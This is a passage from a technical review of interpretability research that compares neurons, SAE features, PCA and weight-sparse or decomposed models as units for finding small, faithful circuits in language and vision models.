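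Even with a share of 100%, the graph can't explain why a head attended to one word and not another, because it takes the attention weights as given. In the indirect-object task, that is most of what there is to explain. The graph also covers only a single prompt. The shares describe influence inside the replacement model, which may reach the same result by a different route. If the original model computes something in two steps, a cross-layer feature could write the final result straight into a late layer, and the graph would show one step. Testing for this requires changing the features' directions in the original model and checking whether the later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

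Pruning also differs from a keep-only test, because it removes nodes that have little influence while the rest of the network is intact. Backup components look useless under that condition.

### Sparse circuits of ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues question whether small circuits require learned features. Earlier comparisons found neurons much less sparse than SAE features, but many of these comparisons treated the coordinates of the MLP's *output* as neurons. An MLP first computes a row of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and then multiplies the row by a matrix to get the output vector. A single active neuron adds a fixed vector to the output, and this vector generally has nonzero entries in all 4,096 coordinates. A computation done by one neuron therefore appears to involve thousands of units when measured in output coordinates.

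They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with four kinds of sentence in which the verb has to agree with its subject, even if another noun comes between them ("The athlete that the managers like" should be followed by "does"). For each kind, they searched for circuits using 300 pairs of prompts and tested them on 40 others. Circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates.

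With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by switching to RelP, a method that treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by a constant. The activation function SiLU, for example, turns an input $a$ into $a \cdot \sigma(a)$, where $\sigma(a)$ lies between 0 and 1. At $a = 2$, $\sigma(a)$ is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. RelP holds the 0.88 fixed and uses it as the slope, so it attributes $2 \times 0.88 = 1.76$ to the input, which equals the output. Using the true slope, 1.09, would attribute 2.18. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this experiment. Arora and colleagues use RelP only to choose the neurons, and they run the finished circuit in the original model.

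With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. This neuron circuit is about as sparse as circuits of features from SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and neurons have no reconstruction error. If anything, the comparison favoured SAEs, since their circuits could include error nodes.

The 200 neurons still depend on the rest of the model. The test ablates only MLP neurons, so the attention heads keep running and can still carry the subject's grammatical number from the noun to the verb. Subject-verb agreement in sentences built from templates is also among the simplest language tasks.

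A small set of neurons may still be hard to interpret, which is why researchers began learning features. Arora and colleagues address this problem by repeating a case study that Anthropic did with attribution graphs. A model can complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" by first going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found small groups of neurons for particular steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by changing those neurons' activations. At least in this case, groups of neurons can be interpretable even where single neurons are not.

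### Image models

In vision transformers, the comparison strongly favoured learned features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of three models and built circuits backwards from the last layer. At each layer, the method keeps the $k$ features with the strongest estimated connections to the features already chosen in the next layer. It sets all others to their median and measures recovery for a range of $k$ values. The table gives the area under the curve of recovery against $k$, averaged over 1,500 photographs, where 100% would be perfect.

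| Unit and search method | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, chosen at random | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Neurons, ordinary gradients | 26.3% | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| SAE features, chosen at random | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| SAE features, ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| SAE features, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

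The correction, which removes noise from the gradients, matters nearly as much as the choice of unit. In the supervised model, it more than doubled the score of the neuron circuits. Without it, neuron circuits might have seemed hardly better than chance.

This doesn't contradict the result for Llama. The circuits run through the residual stream, so the "neurons" here are most likely its coordinates. Like MLP outputs, these coordinates have no nonlinearity of their own, so Arora and colleagues would expect them to do badly. It would be fairer to compare the SAE features with the neurons inside the MLPs. The feature circuits also contain error nodes, which the neuron circuits don't need.

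Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field also found the features more interpretable than neurons in every layer, an advantage that doesn't depend on circuit size. They looked at images that strongly activated a feature or a neuron, without knowing which, and judged whether the unit made sense.

### Sparse features and principal components

Principal components are the obvious baseline for any claim that a few learned directions capture an activation. Delisle and Tan compared learned directions with principal components, using 64 coefficients for each. They excluded the first principal component from the score because massive activations would otherwise dominate the score. One version of PCA used the same 64 components for every token, while an adaptive version chose the 64 with the largest coefficients for each token.

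| Model | PCA, same 64 for all tokens | PCA, best 64 for each token | SAE, 64 features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59% | 47% | 32% |

The figures are the share of the remaining variance left unexplained, so lower is better. The SAE did best in all nine models tested, even though it had to use some of its 64 features for the first principal component and PCA did not.

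Part of the SAE's advantage over fixed PCA comes from choosing which directions to keep. In GPT-2, adaptive PCA chooses its 64 directions from 767, and the SAE chooses from 3,072. Switching from fixed to adaptive PCA closes almost half of the gap to the SAE in GPT-2 (18 of 40 percentage points), but only about a quarter in Llama-3.1-8B.

The columns also measure different things about sufficiency. Fixed PCA confines the whole layer to 64 directions, which would be a sufficient set if the network still worked, but none of these figures measures behaviour. The SAE uses 64 features on each token but different ones on different tokens, so the layer could still need all 3,072.

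### Causal comparisons

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues has a second track that compares neurons, principal components and SAE features by their effect on behaviour. It starts from a guess about the algorithm a model uses. For adding two-digit numbers, the guess might include a variable for whether to carry a one. The experimenter looks for features that hold this variable and tests them with interchange interventions. For example, "17+25" involves a carry and "30+47" doesn't. If we copy the right features from the second run into the first, the model should stop carrying and answer 32 instead of 42.

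For each kind of unit, the benchmark trains a mask that selects the units to swap. It also tests *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns new directions for each variable from examples of how the output should change. The table shows how often a swap produced the predicted output in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers.

| Task and variable | Neurons | PCA | SAE features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
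| Easy science questions, position of the answer | 69% | 72% | 55% | 74% |
| Easy science questions, answer itself | 85% | 84% | 74% | 88% |
| Colour questions, position of the answer | 66% | 53% | 58% | 77% |
| Colour questions, answer itself | 86% | 65% | 80% | 94% |
| Addition, carry | 47% | 37% | 38% | 54% |
| Cities, continent | 68% | 62% | 64% | 75% |

PCA clearly beat the SAEs on science questions, roughly tied with them on addition, and lost on the colour questions. Mueller and colleagues suspect that PCA did badly on the colour questions because it had only about 100 examples. In the best layer, rather than on average, PCA scored 74% on the position of the answer in the colour task, and the SAE scored 65%.

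Plain neurons also did better than SAE features in every row, which is more damaging for SAEs. These neurons were coordinates of a hidden vector, the kind of neuron that Arora and colleagues consider a poor choice. Mueller and colleagues conclude that neither PCA nor SAE features generally improve on neurons. Directions do matter, since DAS beat everything else in the table, but DAS learns its directions using knowledge of the variable, which the other methods don't use.

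The masks in this track had to make the swaps work, but they could be any size. The results therefore show how well each kind of unit separates one variable from others, but not how many units that takes. An SAE could score worse on this track and still give smaller circuits.

There is similar evidence from outside language models. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examines AION-1, a transformer that estimates properties of galaxies from images and catalogue data. One of its inputs is a map marking where a telescope survey detected an object. Shifting this map by 25 pixels lowered the typical brightness estimate by 79%, although the image stayed the same. Kendiukhov then tried to correct the estimates by adding a direction to the model's activations.

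Directions from 15 sparse dictionaries restored between 26% and 75% of the loss. Thirteen of the 15 did worse than the simplest alternative, the difference between the average activations with the right map and with the shifted one. Dictionaries that reconstructed the activations better did not reliably restore more of the loss. Changing only the random seed changed the result by up to 18 percentage points, so an experiment with one dictionary could have favoured either method.

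### Whether retraining finds the same features

An SAE starts training from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to a different dictionary. Delisle and Tan count a feature as *shared* if a second dictionary contains a direction whose cosine similarity with it is at least 0.7. They cite Paulo and Belrose, who found in 2025 that only about 30% of features recurred between two SAEs for Llama-3-8B.

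Delisle and Tan found that the features that matter most to the model were, unexpectedly, less stable across runs than other features in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models. They ranked features by how much the prediction loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

The cause is again the dominant direction that massive activations create. Suppose this direction is $(1, 0, 0)$ and the SAE has to reconstruct $(1.2, 0, 0)$. One run might learn the features $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0.6, -0.8, 0)$, which add up to it. Another might learn $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$, which also add up to it. But the cosine similarity between any feature from one run and any feature from the other is only 0.36, so none counts as shared.

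The same example shows why such features look important. Setting $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ to zero leaves $(0.6, -0.8, 0)$, and the $-0.8$ is a disturbance that was not in the original activation. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each feature that lies outside the dominant direction. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage, so most of the effect is what Li and Janson call spoofing.

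Several remedies work. In the affected models, setting the dominant direction aside before training raised the share of top-50 features that recur, from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Penalising the total activation raised this share from 6.4% to 94.9% in GPT-2, because the two tilted features above need a total activation of 2, while a single aligned feature needs 1.2. For an existing SAE, it is enough to exclude from the ranking the features that lean towards the dominant direction.

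The ranking also matters for control. Delisle and Tan tried to flip a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five features from the top 50. This never worked with the original ranking in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. When they left out the leaning features, it worked on 9%, 32% and 4% of prompts, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where the dominant direction is weaker, it worked on about 65% of prompts either way.

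These remedies stabilise the top-ranked features but not the whole dictionary. Even with the dominant direction set aside, between a third and just over half of all features did not recur.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on different amounts of data and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features that matched the reference under a strict one-to-one criterion rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. In Delisle and Tan's experiments on the same model, 58% of features recurred after 5 million tokens. This figure is not comparable with the 2%, because Delisle and Tan let several features match the same partner and compared runs with equal amounts of data. Reports of a reproducibility rate should therefore include the matching rule.

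The SAEs' performance changed much less than their features. Reconstructions from SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions about as well as the reference did. Single-feature probes were also about as accurate at 5 million tokens as at 500 million. Two dictionaries can therefore contain different features that are each sufficient on their own to detect the same property.

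Matching features one by one may understate how much training runs agree. Both groups cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found in 2026 that features that fail to recur still tend to span the same subspaces from run to run, much as two people can draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. In that case, two unstable features in a circuit identify a plane, but their directions within it vary by chance between training runs.

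## Models built or trained to have small circuits

When a search for a small circuit fails, either the search method is poor or the network has no small circuit. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by putting small circuits into the network. They can write the weights directly, or change the training so that small circuits are likely to form.

### Circuits written in advance

Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr in 2023 to compile programs into model weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention heads and MLPs can do. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) point out that the resulting weights are interpretable because of the compiler, not because of anything the model learned.

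Since the program determines the correct circuit, an experimenter can count a search method's mistakes. Suppose the program needs 10 connections, and a search returns 12, of which 9 are correct. Its precision is 9/12, or 75%, and its recall is 9/10, or 90%. In an ordinary trained model, the experimenter could only compute a recovery score for the same 12 connections, and couldn't tell whether the three extra ones were errors. Even in a compiled model, the correct circuit can depend on the ablation, so the reference circuit has to be defined carefully.

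Several search methods have found compiled circuits exactly, but they may not do as well on trained models. A compiled model contains only what its program needs, so it lacks the backup heads, the heads that work against the right answer, and the neurons shared with other tasks that complicate searches in GPT-2 small. The model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit is probably closer to an ordinary one, and the search method that had worked best on GPT-2 small did worse than chance on it. A method's success on one model with a known circuit is therefore weak evidence that it will work on others.

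### Training with almost all weights at zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published by a team at OpenAI in November 2025, describes a training method in which models learn their own circuits but can't easily form large ones. After every training step, the method sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights it keeps falls gradually during the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. It also keeps only a quarter of the activations at each point in the network. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily help represent many concepts at once, so keeping so few weights should discourage superposition.

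Most of the models have eight layers, and all were trained on Python code. The team wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the code that follows depends on the type.

The circuits are made of much smaller units than the circuits in earlier sections. A *node* is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to in the residual stream. An *edge* is a single nonzero weight. ACDC and edge pruning work on graphs in which a connection between two heads can involve thousands of weights.

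To find the circuit for a task, the team learned a mask over the nodes:

1. Give each node a number. If it is positive, the node stays. If not, its activation is fixed at its average over the training data.
2. Adjust these numbers by gradient descent to reduce the sum of the task loss and a penalty on the number of nodes kept. The switch between keeping and removing a node has no useful gradient, so the method substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve.
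3. Choose the number of nodes at which the loss reaches a target, usually 0.15. In nats, this corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token ($e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86$).

The same mask applies to every prompt and every token position, so the circuit has to work for the whole task.

At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. This factor may overstate the difference. The team measures size in edges, but the pruning removes only nodes, so every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes counts. If 20 neurons each read from 20 coordinates in a dense model, they add 400 edges to the circuit, even if only 40 of those weights matter. The team acknowledges that pruning edges directly would be better.

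In the removal test, fixing a circuit's nodes at their average values while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task. The circuits are therefore necessary as well as sufficient, at least under mean ablation.

Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

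Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability, partly because current processors are built to multiply dense matrices. The team has also had difficulty scaling sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable, and thinks they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

### Two circuits small enough to draw

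The team worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose tasks that looked simple and removed some unnecessary nodes that pruning had left in.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the training data, a string often begins with an opening parenthesis and a quotation mark, which together form one token. The circuit works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to this token. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
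2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. From the end of the string, it therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The team hopes that having so few edges would make it possible to find such a circuit by following the weights, without choosing a task first.

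The second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention channel detects opening brackets. Its head attends almost equally to every token, so its output is an average over the text so far. If $b$ is the number of opening brackets and $n$ the number of tokens, the estimate of nesting depth is proportional to

$$\frac{b}{n}$$

A second head then applies a threshold to the estimate. If the estimate is high enough, this head attends to the text and raises the score for two closing brackets. Otherwise, it attends to an attention sink and contributes almost nothing.

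This mechanism should fail in predictable ways. If the threshold is 0.15, a flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1 and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the circuit gets both right. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens also gives 0.1, so the circuit should mistake it for a flat list. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list should make the circuit mistake the list for a nested one.

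The unpruned model made both kinds of mistake. Its errors on long nested lists varied with the strength of the depth signal. These tests are more informative than a recovery score because the circuit predicted errors on prompts outside the task used to find it.

The bracket circuit is more complicated than the paper's diagram, which shows 7 nodes and 4 edges. The team left out 11 channels in another attention layer, which amplifies the depth signal, and 48 neurons in the last MLP. They compensated by rescaling two of the remaining signals. The six channels in the simplified account have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have 1,217 more. The team doubts that anyone could trace this circuit without prompts for the task.

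### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuit

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Drori measured circuits in nodes, which avoids the problem with counting edges. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third task, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

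Drori then tested whether the pruned circuits reflect what the model does. In one task, the model completes prompts such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsense ones, "is" for male names and "when" for female names. There is no reason to expect the model to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes. When pruning can choose freely among thousands of nodes, it can apparently create a new behaviour as well as isolate an existing one.

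Pruning also changed how circuits worked. In the original model, one head attended strongly to the name. The pruned circuit had no nodes to direct that head's attention, so the head attended equally to all tokens. The circuit still worked because its remaining value channels responded almost only to names. Someone who studied only the pruned circuit would miss an important step in the original computation.

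The clearest failure came from prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori pruned using only prompts with one male and one female name. On these prompts, a circuit can predict the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On such prompts, the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must have mostly used the first name. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to 0 on same-gender prompts, so they had learned to use the second name instead.

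Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but suspects that mean ablation would have been more faithful and needed around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The criticism concerns the pruning method, not sparse training. It applies less strongly to OpenAI's bracket counter, because the unpruned model made the errors predicted from the circuit. But OpenAI also acknowledges that mean ablation isn't a full test of faithfulness. In early experiments, its circuits did much worse when the removed nodes took varied values from ordinary text instead of their averages.

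In a reply to Drori's post, a researcher who works on splitting up weight matrices suggests a stricter test. An adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to ablate to make the result as bad as possible. A circuit that works only because the removed parts cancel would fail this test, since the adversary could remove one part and leave the other.

### Explaining single weights

Some nodes in OpenAI's circuits had the same meaning on all kinds of code, but others did not. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim investigated this without choosing a task. They took single nonzero weights from MLP layers and asked whether a short description could predict when each weight matters.

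They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for these places, each a short Python function, such as one that picks out tokens after a quotation mark. To score a rule $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

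Here $L_0$ is the intact model's loss, $L_\varnothing$ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and $L_f$ is the loss with the weight active only where $f$ holds. They also computed recovery for the opposite rule, which keeps the weight active only where $f$ does not hold. A good rule has high recovery and an opposite with low recovery.

For example, if removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and the rule reduces this increase to 0.0002, the rule's recovery is 0.8. If the opposite rule leaves an increase of 0.0009, its recovery is 0.1. A weight passes if its best rule recovers at least 0.75, the opposite rule recovers at most 0.25, and the best rule applies to no more than half of the text. The strictest version of the test requires a reliably good average result on ten new samples of text.

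| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python model, about 99% of weights zero | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model, about 98% of weights zero | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, same architecture | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 12% to 31% for sparse models. The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they share an architecture and training data. Sparse training made individual weights several times more likely to have a simple description, but most nonzero weights in both sparse models still lacked one. A rule for when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight contributes.

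### Sparse activations instead of sparse weights

The network that Korznikov and colleagues trained on children's stories is sparse in its MLP activations rather than its weights. Each of its five layers has 8,192 MLP neurons, but only the 8 most active can be nonzero at each token, so the model uses at most 40 of its 40,960 MLP neurons per token.

The 11-neuron circuit for "eat" was fairly typical in size. Korznikov and colleagues tried 15 further prompts, each with one clearly favoured next word, and the circuits for 14 of them reached a faithfulness of 0.95 within 50 neurons. The circuit for "paper" never reached that threshold. Across all successful prompts, the median size was 12 neurons, and sizes ranged from 3 for "mirror" to 49 for "door".

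A ten-token prompt can activate at most 400 of the 40,960 neurons, and zeroing an inactive neuron has no effect, so a circuit of twelve neurons is less impressive than it sounds. The paper also doesn't report circuit sizes for its dense models, so it's unclear how much smaller sparse training made the circuits.

Several of the circuits were sufficient but not necessary. Removing the three neurons for "mirror" left 90% of the word's probability, and removing a 20-neuron circuit for the same word left 63%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways, as in the OR network.

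They built the model mainly so that other methods could be tested on a language model whose units are known. To check that the neurons are interpretable, they had a language model describe 100 of them and predict from each description when the neuron would be active. These predictions were 87% accurate, compared with 61% for a dense model with similar loss. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one MLP. The transcoder's best-matching directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the neurons' true output directions, compared with 0.46 for the SAE's. This was a favourable setting for the SAE, because every MLP output was a sum of eight directions from a fixed dictionary.

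Making activations sparse may also require only a moderate increase in width. Korznikov and colleagues estimate from 35 models of different widths and sparsities that reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires an MLP about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. But all these models are tiny, and sparse activations don't limit how many neurons are connected to each other.

### Sparse parts of an existing model

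Training a new model doesn't explain one that people already use, so OpenAI's team also trained sparse models with *bridges* to an existing dense model. At each layer, one bridge maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and another maps them back. Training rewards matching the dense model's predictions when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

The team tested the bridges on two tasks with four-layer models. In the quotation-mark task, they found the coordinate in the sparse model that records the type of mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability for a single mark rose steeply. In the other task, a similar change made a colon more likely after "return True", but the effect was weaker. These results show that the bridge can locate information the dense model uses, but not that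 the dense model computes or uses it through the same circuit.

*Sparse weight decomposition* needs no second model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix $W$ by a product of two sparse matrices:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form one unit, which reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates. The experimenter can rank these units, keep some and replace the rest with their averages, as with neurons. The factors should be sparse because dense ones give each unit too many connections. For example, an MLP matrix in GPT-2 small has 768 rows and 3,072 columns, so a unit with dense factors has $768 + 3{,}072 = 3{,}840$ connections.

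Yan and colleagues compared the method with transcoders and other alternatives in GPT-2 and Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters, after matching how well each replacement preserved the model's predictions. The method's circuits reached the same sufficiency and necessity with fewer connections, and the factorisation used less than 1% of the data that the trained alternatives needed. However, most of these tests replaced a single matrix and left the rest of the model intact. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small required further training of the nonzero values, so it is less clear that the result describes the original weights.

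Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, instead look for parts of the weights that the model needs only on some inputs. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, or *subcomponents*:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent reads along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. A separate network gives every subcomponent an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token. A subcomponent with importance 1 must stay fully on, while one with importance 0.3 should be able to take any setting from 0.3 to 1 without changing the output. Training penalises high importances and tests settings chosen at random as well as settings chosen by an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination.

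This requirement is stricter than the keep-only test. The important subcomponents must be sufficient both alone and together with any selection of the others, and the method tries to learn subcomponents that meet this condition. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both is safe but removing only one isn't, so both count as important. This makes the important set larger, but it excludes circuits that work only because a particular combination of subcomponents was removed.

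Braun and colleagues applied the decomposition method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use at the end of the decomposition, and on average 205 of them (2.1%) were important at each token position. The table shows the model's loss with different subcomponents kept, and the fraction of the original training compute needed to reach the same loss.

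| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Training compute for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all | 2.72 | 82% |
| random settings within the allowed ranges | 2.84 | 27% |
| only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the subcomponents with some importance raises the loss by 0.23 nats, so they are sufficient to reproduce the model roughly. The gap is larger when an adversary searches for damaging settings, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Braun and colleagues argue that complete resistance to an adversary wouldn't be desirable, but they don't claim to have found the right amount of resistance.

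Like the active features of an SAE, the 205 subcomponents are a count per token, so a whole task may need many more.

### Do the results apply to ordinary models?

Sparse training may produce mechanisms that ordinary models don't use, because it penalises computations that spread over many weights, and dense models may rely on such computations to solve the same tasks. OpenAI's team offers some evidence that the two kinds of model are alike. Tokens that are hard for sparse models to predict also tend to be hard for dense ones, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models with different random seeds. But two models can do badly on the same tokens and still compute their predictions differently.

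The bracket counter provides better evidence. Dense models of similar ability also fail on long nested lists, as expected if they too averaged over the text. But other mechanisms might also fail on long lists, and the team didn't trace the circuit in the dense models.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to copy one of their sparse MLPs, which had 8,192. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons, many of them unrelated. This fits the idea that ordinary neurons are hard to interpret because they compress a larger, sparser network. The experiment shows what such compression would look like, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces it, because the dense MLP was trained to copy a sparse one.

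OpenAI's team doesn't expect to build the most capable models this way. Leo Gao, the paper's first author, writes in the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that he accepts the drawback of having to train a new model because the resulting circuits are so clean. In its announcement, the team says its longer-term aim is to fully interpret a model about as capable as GPT-3. If dense and sparse models share recurring patterns of computation, researchers could learn these patterns from that model and then look for them in larger ones.

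Sparse training may also be unnecessary for some behaviours. In Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary dense model, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 MLP neurons for subject-verb agreement, although they left the attention heads intact. OpenAI's circuits include the attention channels, so the circuit sizes aren't comparable. Pruning a dense and a sparse model on the same agreement task, and counting the same kinds of units, would show how much of the difference in size comes from training.
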